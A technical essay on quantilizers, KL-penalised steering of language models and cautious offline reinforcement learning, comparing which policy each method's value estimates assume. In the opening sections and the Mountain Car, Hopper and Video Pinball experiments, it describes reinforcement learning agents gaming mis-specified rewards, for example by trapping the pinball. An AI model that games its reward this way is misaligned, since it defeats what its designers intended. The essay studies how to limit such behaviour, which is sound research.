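Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks the available actions by estimated value, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from these in proportion to their probability under the base policy. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer based on human drivers picks at random from the top 10% of what they do. It imitates the base policy when q = 1, and as q approaches 0, it takes the best action that the base policy ever takes.

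An agent that keeps a tenth of the base policy's probability has to multiply it by 10 to make it add up to 1. If it keeps a fraction q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Suppose actions do damage that the reward leaves out, and that this damage is never negative. The quantilizer's expected damage is then at most 1/q times the base policy's, even if the designer doesn't know what the damage is. If human drivers do 2 points of such damage per trip on average, a 0.1-quantilizer that samples from their policy does at most 20 on average.

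*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests that quantilization may also answer Armstrong's objection to satisficers, because a quantilizer will seldom build a maximiser if its base policy almost never does.

*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing earns the most reward for a given cap on how much more likely any action can become than under the base policy. An agent that makes some action far more likely risks doing far more harm than the base policy would, because all the hidden harm could come from that action. A bonus for staying close to the base policy doesn't remove this risk if the agent always takes the highest-scoring action.

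The guarantee also requires that the stated reward never be lower than true performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. But if half the base policy's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000, the average is zero, and a quantilizer that discards the first half is left only with actions that have hidden losses. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

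The 1/q limit follows from the acting rule alone, so it holds even if a mismatched backup makes the value estimates rank the actions wrongly. The mismatch does affect how much reward the agent collects within the limit.

### Limits that multiply

An agent that quantilizes at every step can depart much further from the base policy over a whole task than in a single step. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, so over T steps a sequence can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base policy. With q = 0.1 and four steps, the limit is 10,000 times.

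Suppose an agent sets four valves on a tank that bursts only if all four are open. The base policy leaves each valve open 10% of the time, independently, so the tank bursts on average once in 10,000 runs. If a flaw in the reward makes open valves look better, a 0.1-quantilizer applied to each valve separately leaves all four open, and the tank always bursts.

If each open valve instead did 1 point of damage on its own, the base policy would average 0.4 points and the quantilizer 4, only ten times as much. The factors multiply when harm depends on a combination of actions, or when early actions lead to states that the base policy rarely visits.

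The designer could set a tighter limit on each step. To keep the overall limit at 10 across four steps, q has to be about 0.56. Across 100 steps it has to be about 0.977, so the agent can discard only the worst 2.3% of the base policy's choices at each step.

### Which values should rank the actions?

A quantilizer that acts several times can rank its actions by the values of the optimal policy, the base policy or its own policy. Suppose the base policy picks one of three first actions with equal probability, then makes a second choice that determines the reward.

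| First action | What the base policy gets next | Optimal value | Base policy's value | 0.1-quantilizer's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Good bet | 40 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Sure thing | 20 every time | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At the first step, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes the top-ranked action, because each action has a base probability of more than 0.1. If it ranks actions by their optimal values, it takes the long shot. The max backup assumes that the agent will then pick the option worth 100, but the quantilizer can only raise that option's probability from 1% to 10%, so it collects 10 on average. If it ranks actions by the base policy's values, it takes the sure thing and collects 20, because these values don't account for the agent choosing better than the base policy at the second step.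 If it ranks actions by the values of the policy it follows, it takes the good bet and collects 40.

Neither mismatched ranking is always better. If the sure thing gave a reward of 5, the base policy's values would still rank it higher, and the agent would collect less than the 10 it gets with optimal values.

The quantilizer's own values are well defined. Write π₀ for the base policy, and consider every distribution p over the next actions that gives no action more than π₀(b)/q. Moving probability from a worse action to a better one raises the average value. The quantilizer fills the best actions up to the limit first, so its average is the highest possible:

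⊗_b Q(s′, b) = max over p ≤ π₀/q of Σ_b p(b) Q(s′, b).

This is a maximum over averages with fixed weights, so it is a non-expansion, and the matched backup has exactly one fixed point. The matched quantilizer also collects as much reward as possible without exceeding the 1/q limit at any step, which is an objective the designer can state.

The agent could also rank complete sequences and sample from the top tenth. In the example, this sequence quantilizer averages 29.3. That is less than 40, but no sequence becomes more than 10 times as likely, whereas the matched stepwise agent makes its one sequence 30 times as likely. The sequence quantilizer takes the long shot once in 30 trips, compared with once in three for the base policy. It then always picks the option worth 100, which is 100 times as often as the base policy picks it in that state. A limit on whole sequences therefore permits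 a large departure from the base policy in one state if the agent seldom goes there.

### Quantilizing over whole policies

An agent can choose among complete sequences only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, it chooses a policy, and the environment partly determines the resulting sequence. Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to this setting for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

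Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later time discounted. Besides the known reward R(s), each state has an unknown penalty P(s) of zero or more, and the designer assumes that the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of R − ηP, where η sets how much the penalty matters. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of time has grown most, so the agent maximises

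E_π[R] − η max_s Z_π(s)/Z_π₀(s).

If the burst tank is a separate state, a policy that makes it 10,000 times as common loses 10,000η. A stepwise quantilizer would have accounted for only a factor of 10 at each valve.

The agent can't solve this problem by considering each state separately, because what it may do in one state depends on how it reaches the others. Kosoy instead uses linear programming, which takes polynomial time, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows that the agent can also find an exact solution in polynomial time. If the discount is constant, some best policy depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise, and it can change with the starting state.

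The problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks the penalty. Against the opponent's best choice, the quantilal policy maximises R − ηP, and a max backup with that penalty gives the correct values. But several actions can then have the same value, and the backup doesn't determine the probability of choosing each one. Kosoy's algorithm also requires knowing a model of the environment and how often the base policy visits each state.

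### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill, but the stated reward is how far right it is at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the stated reward is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the stated reward is the game score, which an agent can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward deducts points for trapping the ball.

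The demonstrations were 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball, all played by humans. Carey ranked the episodes by stated reward, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to copy the actions in the episodes that remained. This version has no backup to be mismatched, because the ranking uses the returns people collected.

Over five training runs, the quantilizers had higher true rewards than reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. The learning agents collected a lot of stated reward by exploiting it. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. The quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three that meets the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

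The networks may have had too little training data. The top 1% contains about 38 episodes in Hopper, but only about 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. The copies were also not exact quantilizers. In Hopper, the agent executed the average of the movements its networks predicted for each joint. This average may be a movement that no demonstrator made, and the 1/q limit doesn't cover such movements.

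### A penalty for leaving the base policy

Language models usually stay near a base policy because of a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from a base distribution p₀:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ_b p(b) log[p(b)/p₀(b)].

The divergence is zero if the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. Because it is an average, it doesn't cap the increase in any single action's probability the way a quantilizer does. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08.

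Suppose an agent makes one choice among actions with values x_b, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. It maximises

Σ_b p(b) x_b − β KL(p‖p₀).

To solve this, let Z = Σ_b p₀(b) e^{x_b/β} and p*(b) = p₀(b) e^{x_b/β}/Z. Taking logarithms gives x_b = β log[p*(b)/p₀(b)] + β log Z. Substituting this for x_b turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is at most zero, so the agent does best with p = p*. The maximum is the soft value, β log Z. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives an optimal policy of the same form for training language models and shows that it is unique.

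If the agent makes further choices, the soft value of the next state replaces the maximum in the backup:

V(s) = β log Σ_b π₀(b ∣ s) e^{Q(s, b)/β}.

This is called a log-sum-exp backup. It approaches the base policy's average with a very large β and the maximum with a very small β. If the base policy picks actions uniformly at random, the backup is Asadi and Littman's mellowmax with ω = 1/β, and it is a non-expansion for the same reason.

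A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token determines the next state exactly. If the only reward r comes at the end, we can substitute each soft value into the one before it. The logarithms and exponentials cancel, which leaves

V(s) = β log E[e^{r/β}],

where E averages over complete responses that the base model writes from s. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this result to learn the values of the best steered model from responses that the unsteered model finishes. The formula wouldn't work in an environment with random outcomes, because it would treat good luck as something the agent could choose.

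### When the ranking flips

Suppose β = 0.1 and a model can begin its answer with prefix A, B or C. After A, the base model earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After B, it always earns 0.3. After C, it earns 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise.

| Prefix | Mean value under the base model | Optimal value without a penalty | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 |
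| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.002 |

The soft value of A is 0.1 × log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.77. Once the model has written A, steering raises the chance of the full reward from 10% to 99.96%, at a penalty of about 0.23. After C, the same steering raises the chance only to about 2%, because raising it further would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward.

Suppose C is removed and the base model starts with A or B equally often. If the designer steers every token by mean values, the model starts with B 88% of the time and earns 0.38 on average. With soft values, it starts with A 99% of the time and earns 0.99. The mean values are accurate for the base model, but they don't account for the steering of later tokens.

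If the designer steers only the prefix and the base model writes the rest, soft values are the wrong ones to use. A model steered by soft values then earns 0.10 on average, while one steered by mean values earns 0.28. If the rest is steered too, A has the higher soft value only when the penalty strength β is below about 0.4.

Steering by the optimal values without a penalty would favor A and C equally. With all three prefixes equally likely under the base model, the steered model would start with C half the time and then usually get no reward.

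### Steering a language model as it writes

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the base model unchanged and train a second network to estimate the final reward from an unfinished response. While writing, the combined system picks each token with a probability proportional to

π₀(token) × e^{λV(response so far plus token)},

where λ plays the role of 1/β. Mudgal and colleagues write the value function as V*, which usually stands for an optimal value, but define it as the expected reward if the base model finishes the response. One of their training methods uses a target that averages over the base model's next tokens, which is Expected Sarsa with the base model as the assumed policy.

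The paper proves that this rule is optimal for an objective that weighs the gain from one token against the divergence at that token. The system is a hybrid because this objective assumes that the base model will write all later tokens, but the system steers those too.

They also tried steering in blocks. The base model writes K versions of the next block of tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest estimate, and the process repeats. No block becomes more than K times as likely as under the base model, so the limits multiply across blocks, as they do for a quantilizer. The bound on the divergence grows by log K − (K−1)/K with each block. For three blocks with K = 6, the bound is about 2.9, the same as for a single choice among 50 complete responses.

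Mudgal and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the response, block steering with K = 6 gave about the same length and divergence as picking the best of 50 complete responses. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, steering single tokens helped little. Block steering helped substantially but was worse than picking among complete responses, and shorter blocks generally did worse.

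This pattern is consistent with a mismatch between the policy the value estimates assume and the one the system follows. The shorter the blocks a system picks among, the more later choices it has to predict, and with complete responses there are none. But estimation error could produce the same pattern. When judging complete responses, the value network agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from.

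In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that the base model's values are a poor substitute for optimal ones. They instead use a second model already trained on the same reward. This model finishes the response from each of ten candidate tokens, and the reward of the finished response serves as that token's value. The assumed policy is now a better model, but the executed policy steers that model further, so part of the mismatch remains. If the available model was trained on a different reward, they reweight its responses to correct for the difference.

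In three tests with 300 prompts each, GPT-4 rated the method's responses at least as good as Controlled Decoding's in 65% to 67% of cases. Their average reward was up to 1.45 times as high. The version of Controlled Decoding used for comparison was approximate and had no trained value network. The method also draws its candidate tokens from the better model, so the gain doesn't come from better values alone.

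Chakraborty and colleagues want to approximate the optimal value computed without a penalty. Using that value exactly would again make the limits on each token multiply across the response. Suppose a response earns 1 only if all eight of its tokens are right, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. The optimal value stays at 1 as long as every token so far is right. With β = 0.1, steering by this value makes each token right 99.96% of the time, so a response that the base model writes once in 100 million attempts becomes almost certain.

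With soft values, the per-token factors multiply to e^{r/β}/E[e^{r/β}] for the whole response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this product is at most e^{1/β}, or about 22,000 when β = 0.1, however long the response is. In the example, the chance of the perfect response rises only to about 0.02%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a bound for their own method that includes a term that grows with the number of tokens.

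### Soft values in practice

Zhou and colleagues show that steering by mean values can fail even when the penalty is very weak. In their example, a left branch always earns 0.1, while a right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 under the base model and otherwise earns 0. The mean values are 0.1 and 0.05, so as the penalty weakens, a model steered by them ends up always going left, while one steered by soft values ends up going right and earning 1.

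They also argue that mean values can produce more divergence if the base model seldom goes left. Their formula counts only the divergence at the first choice. With the second choice included, mean values produce more divergence only if the base model goes right more than 20 times as often as left.

To create training data for the value network, the steered model writes a response up to a random point and the base model finishes it. The network therefore learns to estimate values for unfinished responses that the steered model actually produces.

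The tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. A 1-billion-parameter value network steered 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. Divergences are in brackets.

| Model and test | Unsteered accuracy | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
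| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but its divergence is at most half as large. The same small network also raised the MATH accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1%.

The ranking flip can't explain these results, because each answer is either right or wrong, so the mean value and the soft value both rise with the chance p of a right answer and rank tokens in the same order. But they steer with different strength. With β = 0.1, a token with p = 0.9 gains a factor of 55 over one with p = 0.5 under mean values, but only 1.8 under soft values. For a token with p = 0.01 over one with p = 0.001, the factor is 1.1 under mean values and 9.6 under soft values. Mean values therefore strongly favor the better of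 two prefixes that will probably succeed anyway, but barely favor the better of two that will probably fail. That could account for much of the extra divergence.

Other differences between the methods may account for some of the accuracy. On validation problems, learning the distribution of rewards instead of their average added 0.9 to 2 points, and a second round of data collection added just over 1 point.

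More recent work still uses several kinds of value. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that optimal values with a divergence penalty include the penalty for future divergence, so they differ from both the optimal values without a penalty and the ordinary values of the model that produces the data. Its single-token updates still use the ordinary values. *VIMPO* (2026) also deliberately leaves future divergence out of its values, partly to avoid having to estimate it. Leaving it out can change how options rank. In the earlier example, a steered model earns almost 1 after prefix A, more than a sure 0.9, but A's soft value is only 0.77 because reaching that reward requires so much steering.

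The right values are also hard to compute. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a satisficing method for language models that needs the values of its own optimal policy. It uses Chakraborty and colleagues' estimates instead, because computing that policy during the optimisation is very difficult. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) saves computation by scoring only the base model's most likely tokens. If the value estimates assume that the system can steer towards any token, they may depend on tokens that it never scores.

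### Training for best-of-n

The same mismatch can occur during training. Developers often train a model as if users will see a single response, then deploy it with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best. Suppose one model always writes responses of quality 0.6, while another writes responses of quality 1 with probability 0.3 and quality 0 otherwise. The first model is better for a single response, with an expected quality of 0.6 compared with 0.3. The second is better with best-of-4 sampling, because at least one of its four responses has quality 1 about 76% of the time, which raises its expected quality to 0.76. Someone seeking a harmful response can also sample several times and use the worst one. The expected quality of the worst of four responses is 0.6 for the first model and about 0.008 for the second.

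In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove that a developer can correct for this by changing the reward and otherwise training as usual with a KL penalty. The right change depends on the model that training produces, so the reward and the model must together satisfy two equations, much as a matched agent's values and policy do. Balashankar and colleagues say that solving the equations by alternating between the reward and the model is infeasible for real models, and that it is unclear whether this would find the best solution.

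Their practical method replaces each response's reward with u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower, and then applies a fixed function to u. For best-of-n they use e^{tu}, which makes excellent responses count for much more than good ones. For worst-of-n they use −e^{−tu}, which penalises the worst responses most. They choose t by calculating the results for a simple artificial model, where t = 5 works better for best-of-2 and t = 10 works better for best-of-4. These values also worked better on real models.

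They used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected response beat one that the base model produced by the same procedure. Compared with the best existing method, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. The win rate for harmlessness, judged on the worst response, was up to 5% higher.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends this approach to other ways of combining several samples, and to supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. It contrasts its method with BoNBoN, which removes the need for extra sampling by training a model to imitate the best of n responses with a single one. The method in *Compute Aligned Training* assumes that the extra sampling will continue.

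A model trained to do well when many answers are sampled can be worse when users draw only one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines why training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, can reduce pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. In the example with two models, a developer who trained for best-of-4 would choose the second. If the deployed system later drew only one sample, average quality would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

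## Whose future should a cautious agent trained on fixed data evaluate?

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't act in the environment until training is over. This suits tasks where experiments are slow or dangerous, such as choosing medical treatments. The designer wants the agent to do better than the policy that collected the records, which we again call π₀.

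In principle, a max backup can learn from any policy's steps, as long as the updates keep covering every action. But a fixed dataset usually leaves some actions out.

### Values for actions nobody tried

Suppose the records contain only one action in a certain state, and it is worth 5. The agent's neural network also estimates the values of ten actions that nobody took there. All ten are worth 0, but the highest estimate happens to be 18. The max backup passes this 18 to the previous state, and with γ = 0.99 a state ten steps earlier still gets a value of about 16. An agent that could act would soon try the action, receive 0 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction.

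Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They trained a simulated one-legged robot with DDPG, a method in which one network (the actor) outputs actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. In one test, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned only from a trained expert's data. It soon learned to prefer actions the expert didn't take, and its value estimates diverged.

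These agents are matched, meaning their backups assume the policy they follow, so all their error is estimation error, which arises because the data don't show what that policy earns. With fixed data, a designer may do better by evaluating a policy the agent won't follow, if the data contain much more information about that policy.

### Restricting actions or lowering their values

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the backup matched but restricts both the backup and the agent to recorded actions. With a table of values, the target is

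r + γ max Q(s′, b), where the max covers only actions b recorded in s′.

If each action always has the same outcome and the records consist of complete trajectories, this finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy does at least as well as π₀ from every recorded state. The guarantee doesn't hold when outcomes are random, because an action recorded once may have had a lucky outcome.

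Continuous actions rarely repeat exactly, so the full method trains a model to propose n actions similar to the recorded ones. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The backup chooses its action by the same steps. It also combines the estimates of two critics, with more weight on the lower one, which reduces the estimated value of unfamiliar states. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat π₀ on every task. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing batch methods failed to beat that policy.

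Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but lower the values of actions that the agent favours more than π₀ did. Training minimises

c [E_π Q(s, a) − E_π₀ Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

where the first average is over the agent's current policy π, the second is over recorded actions, and c sets the degree of caution. For a table entry, setting the derivative to zero gives

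Q(s, a) = target − c [π(a ∣ s)/π₀(a ∣ s) − 1].

If the agent takes an action 90% of the time and π₀ took it 30% of the time, the action's estimated value falls by 2c. If the agent takes the only other action 10% of the time and π₀ took it 70% of the time, that action's estimated value rises by about 0.86c. Averaged over the agent's choices, the estimate falls by about 1.71c. This average fall is never negative, so if the targets have no sampling error, the estimated value of the agent's policy is never above its true value. If they do have sampling error, c has to be large enough to outweigh it.

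The backup assumes the same policy the agent follows, but the value estimates are deliberately too low. The deductions carry into later targets, so the agent is also less likely to approach states where it would have to rely on actions that are rare in the data. Kumar and colleagues report returns up to two to five times those of earlier methods on many benchmark tasks.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

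A designer who has access to π₀ itself can let it decide wherever the records are thin. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mark every action that the records contain fewer than N times in a given state. Their agent, SPIBB, takes each marked action exactly as often as π₀ does, and gives all the remaining probability to the best unmarked action. The target averages over the same choices:

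r + γ [Σ_marked π₀(b ∣ s′) Q(s′, b) + (1 − Σ_marked π₀(b ∣ s′)) max_unmarked Q(s′, b)].

This backup provably has a unique fixed point, which is the value of the agent's policy in a model estimated from the data.

Suppose π₀ takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first two are worth 4 and 6, and the records show this reliably. The third appears only twice and has an estimated value of 50, but is really worth −10. A max backup would pass back 50. SPIBB passes back 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 50 = 14.8, which is 12 more than the 2.8 its policy actually earns. The estimate for π₀ is also 12 too high, at 13.8 instead of 1.8, so the agent is still right that its policy beats π₀ by 1.

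Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than π₀. The bound is very loose. For their grid of 25 squares, with four actions and γ = 0.95, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take millions of recorded examples of each action in each square. In their experiments, they typically set N to 10 or 20.

The grid experiment used 100,000 datasets and measured the worst 1% of the resulting policies as well as the average. Ordinary offline learning improved on π₀ on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with a lot of data, because π₀ took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. SPIBB performed about as well as π₀ or better, even in the worst 1%. A variant that can lower the probability of marked actions but not raise it did better in most tests, although the proof doesn't cover it.

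### Evaluating the policy that collected the data

One-step methods avoid unrecorded actions in the backup. They estimate the values of π₀ by applying Sarsa to the records, using the next recorded action in each target. The designer then uses those values to improve the policy once and deploys the result. The agent is a hybrid by design, because its backup assumes π₀ but it follows the improved policy.

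*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared the one-step method with methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve the updated policy. Each version used the same type of penalty for moving away from π₀. The tests used D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets on which an expert scores about 100. With data from a moderately good policy for a one-legged hopper, the one-step method scored 83.3, a few complete rounds of evaluation and improvement scored 53.0, and continual small updates scored 54.2. With data from a random policy for a two-legged runner, the one-step method did worst, scoring 6.9, compared with 13.7 for a few complete rounds and 16.3 for continual small updates.

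Their explanation starts from the errors that a fixed dataset causes. If each recorded or missing step produces the same error ε whichever policy π the agent evaluates, the estimate becomes

Q(s₀, a₀) = q_π(s₀, a₀) + E_π[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …].

The errors act as an extra reward, so each round of improvement also steers the policy towards states where the errors are large and positive. These states tend to have few records. To check this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues evaluated the same policies with new critics trained on separate data. The new critics didn't have the same upward bias, which suggests that the bias came from reusing the data. Their squared errors still grew as the policies moved away from π₀, because the data contained fewer relevant steps.

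*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a similar design for tasks with a limited set of actions. The agent becomes greedy only at deployment.

The weakness of one-step methods is that the values of π₀ reflect its later mistakes. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) demonstrate this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, using a U-shaped maze and records of one optimal trip and 99 random ones. Far from the goal, the values of π₀ are close to zero because a random walk rarely reaches it, so the one-step policy is poor.

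### Which policy earns implicit Q-learning's values?

Implicit Q-learning assumes a better policy than π₀ but still evaluates only recorded actions. It fits a state value V(s) to the recorded actions' values by minimising the average of

w [Q(s, a) − V(s)]², where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.

The result is an expectile. With τ = 0.5 it is the mean, which gives Sarsa, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded action. The backup then uses the target r + γV(s′). Fitting V separately matters when outcomes are random, because an agent that took an expectile of the targets themselves would mistake a lucky outcome for a good action.

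The actor doesn't affect these values. It learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by e^{k[Q(s, a) − V(s)]}, where a higher k favours good actions more strongly.

No single k makes the actor match the backup in every state. Suppose two actions, worth 0 and 10, appear equally often in the data, and τ = 0.9. Then V = 9, which is what an agent earns if it takes the better action 90% of the time. With k = 0.1, the actor takes that action only 73% of the time and earns 7.3, while with k = 1 it takes it nearly always and earns almost 10. A k of about 0.22 would match the backup here. But if the actions were worth 0 and 1, V would be 0.9, which still corresponds to taking the better action 90% of the time, and an actor with the same k would take it only 55% of the time.

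*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives the policy whose value is V. This policy takes each recorded action with a probability proportional to π₀'s, multiplied by τ if the action's value is above V and by 1 − τ if it is below. Its distribution can have several peaks, which the standard actor's single bell curve can't represent.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' method, IDQL, draws candidate actions from a more flexible model of π₀. If it picks among them with the weights above, it follows the policy the backup assumes. But they got better results by always taking the candidate with the highest estimate. They suggest the matched policy does worse because it sometimes takes a poor action. They also tried a backup that matches the exponential weights, using the same kind of soft value as in KL-regularised control, but it was unstable and scored lower.

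Choosing the highest estimate brings back some extrapolation error, because the model can propose actions unlike any in the data. When the model was a simpler network, drawing more candidates lowered the scores, especially in mazes. A better network largely solved this. These errors affect only the current choice, since the backup never uses the proposed actions.

The table gives total D4RL scores for nine walking and running datasets and six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

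| Method | Policy the backup assumes | Acting rule | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | best of the actions similar to the data | the same | – | – |
| SPIBB | π₀ for rare actions, otherwise the best | the same | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | the agent's own, with lowered values | the same | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| One-step | π₀ | π₀ improved once | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | π₀ reweighted by the expectile | weighted imitation | 692.4 | 378.0 |
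| IDQL | π₀ reweighted by the expectile | highest estimate among candidates | 739.2 | 474.6 |

The first three methods with scores are nearly tied on locomotion, where the data include many good trips. On AntMaze, implicit Q-learning scores three times as high as the one-step method. The data there contain few or no complete good routes, so the agent has to join parts of different trips. The comparison isn't exact, because the original one-step implementation used a larger network than is standard, according to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023). IDQL also differs from implicit Q-learning in both its network and its acting rule.

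### Caution in the backup or only in acting

Suppose an agent can choose an option with a known reward of 6, or move to a second state where every action has an estimated value of 10 and a lower bound of 2. The bound is low because the records contain few steps from that state. The move itself appears in the records many times, and there is no discounting.

The designer makes the agent cautious by having it rank actions by their lower bounds, but the backup still passes back mean estimates, so moving has a value of 10. If the agent computes the move's lower bound from the number of times the move appears in the data, that bound is also close to 10, and the agent gives up the 6 and moves. Ranking by lower bounds can't help it in the second state, because every action there has a lower bound of 2. If the backup passes back lower bounds instead, the agent compares 2 with 6 and doesn't move.

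Matching the backup to the acting rule doesn't solve this. Whichever action the cautious rule picks in the second state has a mean of 10, so a matched backup also passes back 10, without the uncertainty about that number. As a result, the agent's choices conflict. It turns down the 6, but would take it in the second state if it were still available.

A designer can also pass the uncertainty back without passing back the lower bound. For example, several critics could each back up their own estimates. If their estimates of the second state's value range from 2 to 18, their estimates for the move that leads there will vary just as much.

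Caution in acting alone is enough if the second state offers a safe choice. Suppose one action there has a reliable value of 7. A backup of lower bounds passes back 7, so the agent moves and collects 7. A backup of means passes back 10, and the agent again moves and collects 7. (The caution here concerns unreliable estimates. An action could pay the same amount every time and still have a low bound, so this differs from an aversion to risky outcomes.)

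The drawback of backing up lower bounds is that the deductions add up. If a ten-step route is really worth 12 and the backup deducts 1 at each step, the route appears to be worth 2, so the agent settles for the 6. Laroche and colleagues saw an extreme case on their grid. A method that planned for the worst environment consistent with the data stayed in the middle, where records were densest, and ignored the goal. Another method, which deducted reward for rare actions, worked well with a penalty setting of 0.003, behaved like ordinary offline learning at 0.002 or less, and also tended to ignore the goal at 0.004 or more.

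The best balance also depends on the dataset. ReBRAC, a 2023 method, penalises distance from recorded actions both when it trains the actor and in the critic's target. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ReBRAC's best settings for the two-legged runner. The critic's penalty is 100 times the actor's with random data, but a tenth of the actor's with data saved from the training of a moderately good agent.

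Pessimistic values may not help much if the designer adds them only at deployment. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) used critics to adjust the actions of an already fixed policy. A critic from conservative Q-learning improved the return in 4 of 12 settings, and one from implicit Q-learning improved it in 5. With the implicit Q-learning critic, the score on the Hopper task fell sharply to about 5 in all three settings that used a mixture of moderate and expert data.

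### Results from 2025 and 2026

Which design looks best depends heavily on the benchmarks used. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the papers introducing these methods tested them on very different subsets of the benchmarks, most often locomotion, where the earlier methods were hard to tell apart.

Newer methods score higher there. Averaged over the nine locomotion datasets, the scores in *UNIQ* (2026) are 78.3 for conservative Q-learning, 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC, which backs up the lowest estimate from a group of critics. UNIQ itself, which adapts its caution to its uncertainty, averages 85.2, which is lower than ReBRAC even though the paper describes it as surpassing ReBRAC. In *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a modernised ReBRAC had the best overall results among the methods compared on both D4RL and the newer OGBench, though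 it still did poorly on some of OGBench's 235 tasks.

Evaluating π₀ is also still competitive enough that new designs use it. SHARSA, from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), estimates the values of π₀ with targets that sum several recorded rewards. It improves on π₀ only at deployment, by sampling possible subgoals and choosing among them by value.

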